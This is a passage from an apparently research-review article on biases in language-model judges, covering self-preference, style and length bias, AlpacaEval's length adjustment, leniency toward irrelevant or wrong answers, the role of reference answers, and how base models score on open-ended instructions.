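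These correlations don't prove that a high likelihood raises the score. Wataoka and colleagues point out that improbable text may come from subjects the judge knows little about, and that ignorance could lower the score whatever the wording. Measured self-preference can also come from mistakes. A judge that can't solve a problem may accept its own wrong solution, but it might accept another model's wrong solution just as readily. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies, controlling for this, and attributed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, on average, to the judges' uncertainty.

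*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of a judge's bias can be explained by likelihood. The judges and candidates came from four model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A candidate received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of its own family than from other judges. Judges also assigned about twice the probability to the average token in a same-family answer.

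When the researchers added likelihood to their statistical model, the estimated effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61%. They warn that this isn't the share of the bias that likelihood causes, because some other property could make an answer both more predictable to a judge and more appealing to it. They write that a proper test would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality. This is hard to do because rewriting an answer to make it less predictable may also make it less clear.

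Perplexity also leaves much of a judge's preference unexplained. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), judges chose between answers in English and answers in other languages. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Judges could still favour English when the two answers had the same perplexity.

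Probable text is not always fluent. In the sample in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a repetitive passage has one of the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence with an unexpected word has the highest. A judge could give the repetitive passage a low score and still show likelihood bias on normal prose.

### Changing the style and keeping the content

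Experiments that change an answer's presentation but not its content provide better causal evidence. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer each of 50 questions in two versions with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. Five judges compared the versions in both orders. The style bias is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so a judge that always declared a tie would score 0.

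| Judge | Style bias | Chose markdown in the 30-pair check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% |

The last column comes from two annotators, one of them Soumik, who compared 30 of the pairs to check whether people share this preference. They chose markdown 57% of the time but agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs, barely more than chance, so their choices were close to arbitrary. With so few verdicts, the human figure could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 70%. The two Gemini judges and Claude are well above that range, Llama is just above it, and GPT-4o is inside it.

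The preference also depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose the markdown version every time on mathematics questions, but on creative writing Claude had no preference and GPT-4o tended to choose prose.

Position bias was at most 0.04 in the same study, far below the style bias of four of the judges. But Soumik measured it by showing a judge two identical answers, which makes a tie the obvious verdict. Awuni and colleagues used different answers and older judges, and found that reversing the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. The low figure therefore doesn't justify judging each pair in only one order.

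Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, tested more elaborate changes in tone. They took research ideas from 600 machine-learning conference papers and had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, for example by adding grand claims, confidence or emphasis on novelty. Others changed the substance by removing support, introducing a logical flaw or adding information. Human annotators checked a sample of the style changes and found that about 93% preserved the scientific content.

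Across four general-purpose judges, a change of style moved scores by an average of 0.57 points compared with a neutral paraphrase. Clarity scores moved by an average of 1.19, which is partly reasonable because clarity is a matter of presentation. But feasibility scores moved by 0.70, even though confident wording doesn't make an experiment easier to carry out. The measure ignores the direction of each change, so ordinary variation between a judge's scores also raises it.

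The researchers then tested whether judges would score a strong idea in plain language above a weak one in persuasive language. The judges did so only 55% of the time, with ties counted as failures. One poor judge, Llama 3.1 8B, lowered the average, which would be 70% without it. Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller model, reached 94% when it judged without any background literature, so resistance to persuasive wording varies widely between judges.

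These experiments show that formatting and tone can change a verdict, but neither study measured the probability the judge assigned to each version, so they don't establish that likelihood is the reason.

### Length bias and the adjustment for it

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges preferred the longer of two summaries in about 74% of the pairs where they picked a winner, although the winner was on average only 13 or 14 words longer. The longer summary may often have been better, since a few extra words can add another important fact.

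Soumik separated length from content by having a model expand short answers without adding new facts. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the longer version, with biases of +0.44 and +0.40, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so less strongly, at +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version at −0.12. When the shorter version was a complete answer with the end cut off, all five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

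*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a much smaller length bias, below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench. It used one prompt and one way of measuring length, and cautions against generalising from them. Neither result shows that a new judge is free of length bias.

AlpacaEval corrects for length after the judging is finished. Dubois and colleagues fit a statistical model to the judge's preferences, with separate terms for the models, the length of their answers and the instruction:

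P(judge prefers m to b) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

Here m is the model under test, b is the baseline, and logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The length term is

φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)

The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts for this pair of models. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all instructions. This estimates what the win rate would be if the two models' answers were equally long.

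Suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 0.8, the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the instruction term is zero. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.61. The judge prefers the answer with probability logistic(0.21), about 55%. Without the length term, the probability is logistic(−0.4), about 40%, so in this example the judge favours the model's answer only because it is longer.

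Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment by telling models to be concise or detailed. Depending on the instruction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the adjustment and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The adjustment also brought the ranking of models closer to human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98.

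But the formula has no term for relevance. Suppose a model's swapped answer is exactly as long as the baseline's, and the judge prefers it because it reads well. The length term is zero, so the adjustment changes nothing and the win still counts. A long irrelevant answer loses only the advantage it got from its length. A researcher could add a relevance term, but would first have to measure the relevance of each answer, which the judge was supposed to do.

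### Whether good presentation should count

A judge that rewards good presentation may be working as intended, because people value it too. Headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to use, which fits Soumik's finding that the preference for markdown was weakest in creative writing. AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length because the people in its data had biases similar to the judge's.

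The reply works for a judge meant to predict which answer users will like, provided that it gives presentation about as much weight as they do. Many judges give it more. Ohi and colleagues, Wataoka and colleagues and Soumik all measured bias by comparing judges' choices with people's, so a preference that both shared equally would not have counted as bias. Removing the effect of length from AlpacaEval brought its ranking closer to human votes. Dubois and colleagues also note that once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit its biases in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

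The reply is much weaker when the researcher has asked about relevance or correctness. An answer that names Charlotte Brontë as the author of *Pride and Prejudice* is still wrong when it is well formatted, even if readers find it more convincing. Human ratings are an imperfect standard here because people can make the same mistake. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as language models. A judge can therefore agree closely with human preferences and still score false answers too highly.

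## How judges score irrelevant and wrong answers

Giving a judge deliberately bad answers, such as answers swapped between questions, and measuring how far its scores fall is a more direct test than checking its agreement with human ratings.

### Mismatched questions and answers

Šindelář and Bojar (2025), in *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*, ran such a test as part of a shared task, in which several teams build systems for the same problem. Some systems answered questions about a text, and others served as judges, scoring the answers from 0 to 100. The texts included fact-checks of Czech politicians, textbooks and lecture transcripts. The judges received the text, the question and the answer, but no reference answer. Two teams submitted usable judges, built on Gemma-3-27b and Mistral-7b, and the organisers added one built on GPT-4.1-nano.

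The organisers then broke the match between questions and answers. One test changed the questions and another swapped the answers, with these mean scores:

| Judge | Ordinary pairs | Test with the smaller falls | Test with the larger falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27b | 82.9 | 67.4 | 59.4 |
| Mistral-7b | 62.5 | 58.8 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 65.5 | 49.4 | 26.4 |

Šindelář and Bojar expected mean scores close to zero, because the altered pairs almost never made sense. Only GPT-4.1-nano's mean came near zero, and only in one test. Mistral's scores hardly changed.

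The paper's table captions and main text are inconsistent about which test lowered scores more. According to the captions, scores fell more when the questions were changed than when the answers were swapped for answers to other questions, from the same section where possible. According to the main text, swapping the answers lowered scores more. The main text seems more likely to be right, because in its description the systems responded to the changed questions, and a sensible response to a strange question can deserve a high score.

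In one of the published examples, the text describes the election committee of the Czech Pirate Party, and the question asks how genetically modified bacteria produce human insulin. GPT-4.1-nano correctly answered that the text provides no information about this, and Gemma gave it 100. A Llama model described insulin production in some detail and got 95. Šindelář and Bojar count that score as a mistake because the systems had to answer from the text alone, but the answer does address the question. A third system replied with the duties of the election committee, the only answer of the three that was irrelevant to the question, and got 0. Gemma's high average on mismatched pairs therefore probably overstates how often it passes irrelevant answers. Šindelář and Bojar doubt, however, that sensible replies explain all of the high scores.

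The averages also don't show how the judges used the scale. Mistral's scores had a standard deviation of about 48, which is consistent with giving almost only 0s and 100s. If so, it gave 100 to about 62% of the ordinary answers and 58% or 59% of the mismatched ones. Its average score for answers written by experts was only 72.7, compared with Gemma's 94.7.

Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano were better at penalising cruder damage. When the organisers shuffled the words of the answers, or replaced the text with one from a different kind of source, the mean score fell to 32.9 for Gemma and 13.3 for GPT-4.1-nano, though Mistral still averaged 55.4. Šindelář and Bojar suspect that the judges confuse a correct answer with one on a similar subject. They also cite one team's system for writing questions, which supplied raw excerpts from the text in place of proper reference answers. The excerpts usually contained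 the right information but didn't pick it out, yet the judges gave them an average of 70.1, compared with 68.0 for the same team's actual answers.

Disagreement between judges might be a warning sign. Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano put 82% of ordinary answers in the same third of the scale, but only 65% of swapped answers. Disagreement would not help detect questions with their words in random order, though, because the two judges agreed 85% of the time on those.

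These were small models, and most of the judges did little or no reasoning, so the figures are weak evidence about the best judges of 2026. The test is still in use. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, has its three judges score the model solution to a different case and a bare repetition of the case facts alongside the real answers, to show where worthless answers fall on each judge's scale.

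### One-word answers to trivia questions

A judge with a reference answer should easily reject irrelevant answers, because they don't match it. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Judging the Judges: Evaluating Alignment and Vulnerabilities in LLMs-as-Judges*, which shares its main title with Soumik's later study. They used 400 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with short answers. Nine models, including base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, answered the questions. Eleven language-model judges then compared each answer with the references and replied "correct" or "incorrect". Human markers agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time, so the right verdict was rarely in doubt.

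The researchers also gave the judges dummy answers that were wrong for every question, which were "Yes", "Sure" and the question itself repeated. The judges mostly rejected the repeated question, but some accepted "Yes" and "Sure" surprisingly often. Llama-2-70B accepted a significant number of dummy answers, although its verdicts on real answers agreed fairly well with people's. Some judges also rejected answers copied word for word from the reference. Outputs with no real content have also scored highly on automatic benchmarks.

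Suppose the question is who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the reference is "Jane Austen" and the answer is "Sure". Thakur and colleagues suggest that, because "Sure" contains nothing to compare with the reference, the judge fails to identify it as the text to evaluate. It evaluates the reference instead and outputs "correct". A wrong name such as "Charlotte Brontë" can be compared with the reference. The researchers describe this explanation as a guess that needs further work.

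Their error analysis supports the point about wrong names. They sorted one base model's mistakes by type and checked which ones the two best judges caught when given a reference answer. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, and Llama-3-70B rejected 96.6%. Both judges accepted most incomplete answers, though. For example, if a question asks for the five Tudor monarchs, "Edward" and "Mary" without their numbers are too vague under the marking rules. GPT-4 Turbo rejected only 33.9% of such answers, and Llama-3-70B rejected 23.3%.

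### Putting a number on leniency

Thakur and colleagues also estimated how each judge behaves when it doesn't apply the marking rules properly. In their model, the judge gives the right verdict with probability P_c. Otherwise it guesses, marking the answer "correct" with probability P₊ regardless of the answer. P₊ was above 0.5 for ten of the eleven judges, which means they tended to pass answers when guessing.

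The two probabilities convert directly into sensitivity and specificity. A good answer passes if the judge applies the rules, or if it doesn't and the coin happens to land on "correct":

sensitivity = P_c + (1 − P_c) × P₊

A bad answer fails if the judge applies the rules, or if the coin lands on "incorrect":

specificity = P_c + (1 − P_c) × (1 − P₊)

For Llama-2-70B, P_c is 0.66 and P₊ is 0.99. Its sensitivity is therefore 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.99, or nearly 1.00, and its specificity is 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.01, or about 0.66. It passes almost every good answer and about a third of the bad ones. The last column below gives the average share of answers each judge passed across the nine models. Human markers passed 69.8%.

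| Judge | P_c | P₊ | Sensitivity | Specificity | Answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 68.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 72.4% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 79.4% |

GPT-4 Turbo passed slightly fewer answers than people did, even though it tended to mark doubtful answers "correct". Good answers outnumbered bad ones by more than two to one, so the 4% of good answers it rejected roughly offset the 9% of bad answers it passed. Errors that cancel out can therefore make an average look accurate.

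Adding the two formulas gives P_c = sensitivity + specificity − 1, so the model restates a judge's errors without explaining them. It also treats all bad answers alike. Llama-2-70B's specificity of 0.66 comes from real models' mistakes, which were mostly wrong names, so we can't use it to predict how often the judge would mark "Sure" correct.

Some judges are far more lenient. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the AICET centre at the National University of Singapore, reports judges that accepted more than 96% of good answers (sensitivity) but rejected less than 25% of bad ones (specificity). A majority vote among several of these judges helped only a little, presumably because they accepted many of the same bad answers.

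### Polished answers that miss the instruction

Testing whether a judge favors good writing over relevance requires irrelevant answers that are well written, unlike "Sure". *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark for this called LLMBar. It has 419 instructions, each with one answer that follows the instruction and one that doesn't, and the judge has to pick the better answer. The answers in 100 of the pairs come from existing collections. The other 319 pairs form the adversarial set, in which the bad answer often looks better than the good one.

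The largest part of the adversarial set pairs each instruction with a neighbour. A program picks the most similar instruction in a collection that still falls below a similarity cutoff, so that the task is different. For "Name the author of *Pride and Prejudice*", the neighbour might be "Describe the main characters of *Pride and Prejudice*". A weak model produces the good answer by responding to the original instruction. The bad answer is a response to the neighbour from a stronger source, such as ChatGPT or a human writer. Like the answer about the Thames, it was swapped in from another instruction, but it is on nearly the right subject and is better written than the good answer.

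For other pairs, GPT-4 wrote either the neighbouring instruction or an attractive but unhelpful answer to the original one. The researchers wrote 46 more pairs by hand. They filtered all but these hand-written pairs with four ChatGPT judges, each of which saw the answers in both orders. If most of the eight verdicts were right, they discarded the pair as too easy. They then checked and corrected the remaining pairs by hand. In a sample of 60 adversarial pairs, two experts who had not built the set chose the same answer 95% of the time.

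GPT-4 was the best judge, and its accuracy depended on the prompt. Guessing would score 50%.

| What GPT-4 received or did | Accuracy on the adversarial set |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 73.1% |
| Rules | 80.8% |
| Rules and written reasoning | 76.6% |
| Rules and metrics | 82.0% |
| Rules and a reference | 82.6% |
| Rules, metrics and a reference | 82.8% |

The rules are general advice, such as to "prioritize evaluating whether the output honestly executes the instruction". Before judging, GPT-4 wrote the metrics, a list of requirements for a good answer to the particular instruction, and the reference, its own answer to that instruction. All three together added about 10 points, and most of the gain came from the rules alone. GPT-4 could evidently recognise many of the irrelevant answers but didn't give relevance enough weight until the prompt included the rules.

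The additions helped most on the pairs with neighbouring instructions, raising accuracy from 64.2% to 85.4%. They didn't help when the bad answer was GPT-4's own attempt at an unhelpful response. Accuracy on those pairs went from 76.6% to 72.3%, a difference of about two pairs out of 47. Accuracy also fell when the judge wrote out its reasoning, which Zeng and colleagues found often dwelt on the surface qualities of the better-looking answer.

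Weaker judges did much worse. ChatGPT and Llama-2-70B barely beat guessing, although the filtering made the set unfairly hard for ChatGPT. Reward models trained on preference data usually chose the wrong answer. Two were right on 31.1% and 38.0% of the adversarial pairs, and one chose the polished answer to the neighbouring instruction in 82% of cases.

These figures don't show how often judges make such mistakes in ordinary use, since the researchers kept only the pairs that ChatGPT had judged wrongly. On the 100 ordinary pairs, GPT-4 was right 93.5% of the time even with the plain prompt.

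### Results for newer judges

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested current judges on all 419 pairs of LLMBar. Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning was right 91.4% of the time. GPT-5.6 scored 89.6% with reasoning and 87.8% without it, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 74.2%.

The 82.8% from 2023 leaves out the easier ordinary pairs, so it isn't comparable with these scores. When each part of the benchmark is weighted by its number of pairs, GPT-4 scores 76.5% overall with the plain prompt and 87.2% with the best one. Three years later, the best judge is therefore about four points above a well-prompted GPT-4 and close to the 94% agreement between experts on the whole benchmark. Cheap judges can still score no higher than GPT-4 did with the plain prompt.

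Reasoning now helps on this benchmark. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, rose from 67.3% to 84.7% when Subramanian allowed it up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning before its verdict. The effect has reversed perhaps because developers now train models to reason, which GPT-4's developers had not done in 2023.

Checklists, which resemble Zeng and colleagues' metrics, help weaker judges. Subramanian tested 14 decision models, which return a probability for each possible answer to a set question and write no text. In one version, the models chose directly between two responses. In another, they answered yes-or-no questions about whether each response was correct, stayed focused and followed the instruction, along with a few questions written for the particular prompt. The checklist raised accuracy on LLMBar by 8 to 17 points for four of the weaker models, including Clef, which went from 64.0% to 81.1%. It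 did not improve the accuracy of the strongest models.

The Focus part of RewardBench 2 tests relevance more directly. In Wang, Brahman and colleagues' tests of backward inference, small prompted judges did little better than guessing on this part, and even GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 picked an off-topic response about a quarter of the time. Newer judges do well on RewardBench 2 as a whole. In Subramanian's test on a sample of 300 prompts, Opus 5.5 with reasoning scored 88.5%, GPT-5.6 with reasoning 87.8% and Haiku 5.5 76.2%. These totals also cover factuality, mathematics and other subjects, so they don't show how much of the improvement is in relevance.

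### Why false answers pass without a reference

A judge can detect an irrelevant answer from the prompt alone, by comparing the answer with the instruction. Without a reference answer, nothing in the prompt contradicts the false Brontë answer, so the judge has to know who wrote the novel to detect the error.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models a judge without a reference answer as relying only on its own ability to solve the problem, so in effect it has to answer the question before it can mark a response. In a simple version of this model, a question has four possible answers, and the judge works out its own answer and passes a response only if the two match. If the judge is right 90% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly, it passes 90% of correct responses and about 3% of responses giving any particular wrong answer. If it guesses at random, it passes 25% of both correct and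 wrong responses, so its verdicts don't help tell them apart.

That version explains why verdicts become uninformative but not why they become generous. A judge that passed only the responses matching its own guess would fail most answers to questions it didn't understand, yet real judges often pass them. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on responses to 5,000 prompts and found that the ratings bunched near the top of the scale, which it attributes to most responses looking strong in isolation. A judge that can't check a claim can still tell that an answer is well written and on the subject, qualities that usually go with good answers.

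*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that a judge's knowledge makes the difference. Finance professionals wrote 160 hard questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and the experts failed any answer that contained a mistake. Five of the models then acted as judges, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

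The table gives the judges' agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa. It covers only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, so that one of GPT-4o's answers could serve as a reference.

| Reference in the prompt | Judge had answered correctly | Judge had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Written by GPT-4o, confirmed correct | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.56 | 0.22 |
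| Written by an expert, then altered to be wrong | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Without a reference, agreement was far lower on questions the judge couldn't answer, and a correct reference restored much of it. Qwen 2.5 7B with an expert's reference could judge better than GPT-4o without one. Having the judge write its own reference doesn't solve the problem, because the reference is wrong on the questions the judge can't answer. On questions GPT-4o couldn't answer, its kappa in pairwise comparisons fell from 0.86 to 0.16 when it used its own answers as references.

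Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found the same kind of generosity in three languages. They first ran calibration experiments to test each judge's knowledge of the task, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. Without a reference answer, the judges tended to give credit for incorrect answers. Adding one changed up to 85% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts in some settings, and the new verdicts generally agreed with those of human annotators on the answers that people had also marked. Kranti and Vajjala therefore recommend checking a judge on a sample with references before using it without them.

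### The same answers with and without a key

Newer judges know more, but some questions have answers that a model can't be expected to know. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a certain group of devices. A program computed the right answers from a database of 45,441 device records. Six systems, all using Qwen3-14B to write their answers, got 20.4% of them right. Three judges then marked the answers with and without the computed key. The error rates convert to these figures:

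| Judge | Sensitivity with key | Sensitivity without | Specificity with key | Specificity without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.7% | 69.3% | 99.9% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.4% | 58.9% | 89.7% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.7% | 77.6% | 83.0% | 42.0% |

With the answer key, Opus was almost never wrong. Without it, Opus passed 11.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 30.7% of the right ones, so a strong judge that can't check an answer may become too strict instead of too generous. The Qwen judges passed about half of the wrong answers. Since most answers were wrong, this greatly inflated the share of answers marked right. Qwen3-8B marked 62.1% as right, three times the true figure.

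Without the answer key, both Qwen judges also ranked the worst system first. That system answered from memory and was right 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-14B passed 67.9% of the system's wrong answers and Qwen3-8B passed 91.3%. Qwen3-14B had generated these answers itself, so it may have repeated the same mistakes when judging them, as would be expected if judges re-solve the questions.

Opus passed 46.6% of the wrong answers from the system that could query the database, but only 6% to 11% of those from systems that searched the literature. A query can return a precise, plausible number that answers a slightly different question, such as a mean instead of a median. The share Opus passed fell to 26.0% when it could see the queries and their results, which let it catch some of these errors, and to 0.8% when it had the answer key.

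Supporting documents were not an adequate substitute for the answer key. When Han and colleagues gave Opus up to eight passages a system had retrieved, plus any database queries, its kappa rose only from 0.557 to 0.576. A few passages can't confirm a median that depends on hundreds of papers. Documents help more if they contain the answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on 500 pairs where only one answer was correct. It was 0.645 when the judge had no supporting information, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of the reference answer's advantage is that a correct answer repeats it, so the judge only has to notice the match.

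### When a reference misleads

Krumdick and colleagues checked the references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's 40 mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or contained invalid reasoning. When the reference was deliberately wrong, the judges agreed poorly with experts, even on questions the judges had answered correctly themselves. This suggests that they relied on the reference over their own knowledge.

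*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found the same deference in the marking of physics answers. In one part of the test, judges given a correct solution, or none, differed from human markers by about 4% to 12% of the available marks. When judges were given a false solution, the difference was 29% to 60%, and some correct answers received almost no marks because they didn't match that solution.

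Even a correct reference can mislead a judge if the instruction allows many good answers. A judge given one travel post about Hawaii as a reference may mark down another because it describes different beaches. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports signs of this in 310 summaries, where the judge flagged more error-free sentences as mistakes when it was given a reference summary. The increase was small, and it was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

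Subramanian found that reference answers can raise or lower a judge's accuracy. GPT-5.6 wrote one short reference for each prompt, and the decision models checked whether a response's final answer agreed with it. On JudgeBench, where only one of the two responses is correct, the references raised the accuracy of DReX-Max, one of the two strongest decision models, from 83.7% to 91.0%. On RewardBench 2, which includes many open-ended prompts, they lowered it from 87.0% to 81.8%. The three next strongest models also did worse there with references, but the ten weaker ones did better, so even an imperfect reference can help a weaker judge.

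## How base models score on open-ended instructions

Measuring the gain from instruction tuning requires scores for both the base model and the tuned one. Judges give base models very low scores, but much of the shortfall comes from how the models write and where they stop. Changes that teach a model nothing about which answer fits which question can remove a large part of the shortfall.

### What the judge sees

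*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes how a base model may repeat an instruction, make up further questions, add background, or answer in a way that people find incoherent or unhelpful. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", which a base model might continue with "Give me a recipe for cake". Recent models still behave like this. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows a Ministral 3 base model treating an instruction as text to complete.

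A base model may also keep writing after a correct answer, as Llama 3.1 405B Base did after naming George W. Bush. The judge scores the whole output, and the correct answer may be a small part of it.

Surplus text can also lower a capable model's score a lot. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, put three unanswered questions into the prompt before the real one. The instruction-tuned model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 sometimes answered all of them, and its average first-turn score on MT-Bench fell from 7.92 to 4.29 out of 10, even though its knowledge was the same.

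Human raters also reject most of what base models write. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, had three students rate outputs for AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. The students rated 94% of the outputs from the base model Llama-3.1-8B unacceptable, and between 94% and 99% of those from three other base models. The rating guidelines ruled out repetition and unrelated content, so a correct answer followed by a page of other text could fail.

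### Win rates against an instruction-tuned model

Hewitt and colleagues measured how much of this shortfall remains after various kinds of incomplete training. They first trained Llama-2-7B on LIMA, a set of 1,030 instructions with answers, to produce an ordinary instruction-tuned model as a baseline. They then compared other versions of Llama-2-7B with this baseline on AlpacaEval, using the length-controlled win rate, and did the same with OLMo-7B.

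Response tuning trained a model on LIMA's answers with an empty space where each instruction had been, so the model could learn what answers look like but not which answer belongs to which instruction. Other runs kept the instructions but used a single narrow task, such as writing a poem for a given title or listing the moves of a chess game between two players with given ratings.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
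|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA answers without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

(The paper's introduction gives the poetry model 23.7%, which is the mathematics model's figure in the results table.)

Most of the narrowly trained models answered ordinary questions normally, but with traces of their training. When asked how US states got their names, the recipe model began with a hyphen, as all its recipes did, then gave a fairly coherent answer. The mathematics model often ended its answers with four hash signs and a whole number, as in its training data, whatever the question was about.

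The chess model wrote chess games in reply to almost everything, and it won about as rarely as the base model. So the judge didn't reward every change in format. But a list of chess moves is easy to recognise as a non-answer, which makes this a weak test of whether the judge would reject irrelevant prose.

### Three hand-written rules

Hewitt and colleagues then improved the base model without training it at all. At each step they gave every possible next token *w* a score *r*(*w*) from three rules, and changed its probability as follows:

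new probability of *w* = base model's probability of *w* × e^(*r*(*w*)) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A score of zero leaves a token's weight unchanged, a positive score raises it, and a negative score lowers it.

The first rule makes the answer end sooner by giving the end-of-text token a score of 15 × (tokens written so far) / 250. After 50 tokens the score is 3, which multiplies the token's weight by about 20. After 150 tokens it is 9, which multiplies the weight by about 8,000.

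The second rule changes the weights of 15 tokens, each by a fixed amount at every step. It lowers "I" and "should", for instance, because base models often used such words when wrongly refusing requests. It also lowers the characters in the chat template's markers, which the base model tended to copy. It slightly raises the exclamation mark and the markdown symbols for headings and lists. The third rule gives a score of −1.5 to any token already in the answer, which cuts its weight to about a fifth.

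| Version of Llama-2-7B | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Base model | 2.4% |
| All three rules | 24.4% |
| Without the rule for ending sooner | 10.4% |
| Without the rule against repetition | 14.3% |
| Without the changes to 15 tokens | 16.3% |

The rule for ending sooner made the most difference, but all three rules contributed. The researchers had adjusted them by hand on a separate set of 56 instructions.

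Hewitt and colleagues published three answers without picking the best, and they consider only one really good, an explanation of how to play kickball. The answer to a question about the names of US states began with the country's size and population and then described its European settlers. It is fluent and on a related subject, but it doesn't address the question. They add that many other answers were more reasonable. Still, a win rate can't show how many wins came from answers like the one about the states, and the judges in the mismatched-answer tests often gave such answers high marks.

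### Closing the gap without teaching relevance

The three rules are the clearest evidence that a judge's score can rise without any training in relevance. They depend on the answer's length and the words already in it, not on the instruction, and they leave the model's weights unchanged. The rise from 2.4% to 24.4% therefore can't come from new knowledge or a new link between instructions and answers. The base model must already have had the information behind any improved answers that are relevant, and the judge must have rewarded something other than relevance in any that aren't.

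Response tuning changes the model's weights, so the argument needs more support in this case. A model might learn the link between questions and answers indirectly, since some training answers begin by restating the question. Hewitt and colleagues found 99 such answers in LIMA and had GPT-4 rewrite them without the restatement. OLMo's response-tuned version then won 43.3%, almost the same as before. The words "user" and "assistant" in the chat template might also help the model learn the link, but when the researchers replaced them with "A" and "B", Llama-2-7B's win rate fell only from 43.3% to 41.8%.

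Most likely, as the response-ranking test suggested, the link comes from pretraining and the model only needs to make answers in general more probable.

The share of the gap that the rules and response tuning close depends on the scale. A 50% win rate means equal quality, so the gap is 47.6 percentage points. The rules close 46% of it, and response tuning closes 86%. But equal gains in win rate don't reflect equal gains in quality, because moving from 2% to 12% takes a larger improvement than moving from 40% to 50%. AlpacaEval's length adjustment uses log odds, the logarithm of wins divided by losses. On that scale, the rules close 69% of the gap and response tuning closes 93%.

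Human ratings also show an improvement from response tuning, so the gain isn't just a product of the language-model judge. In An and colleagues' test, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers rated unacceptable fell from 94% to 13% after training on LIMA's answers alone, and to 7% after training on the full instruction-answer pairs.

An and colleagues also had GPT-4 score answers from 1 to 5 on several criteria. Training on the answers alone raised the model's factuality score from 2.64 to 3.87, even though its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell slightly. The model evidently hadn't learned more facts. A text that never answers the question contains few facts that a judge could credit, and the polish of the tuned answers may also have raised the score.

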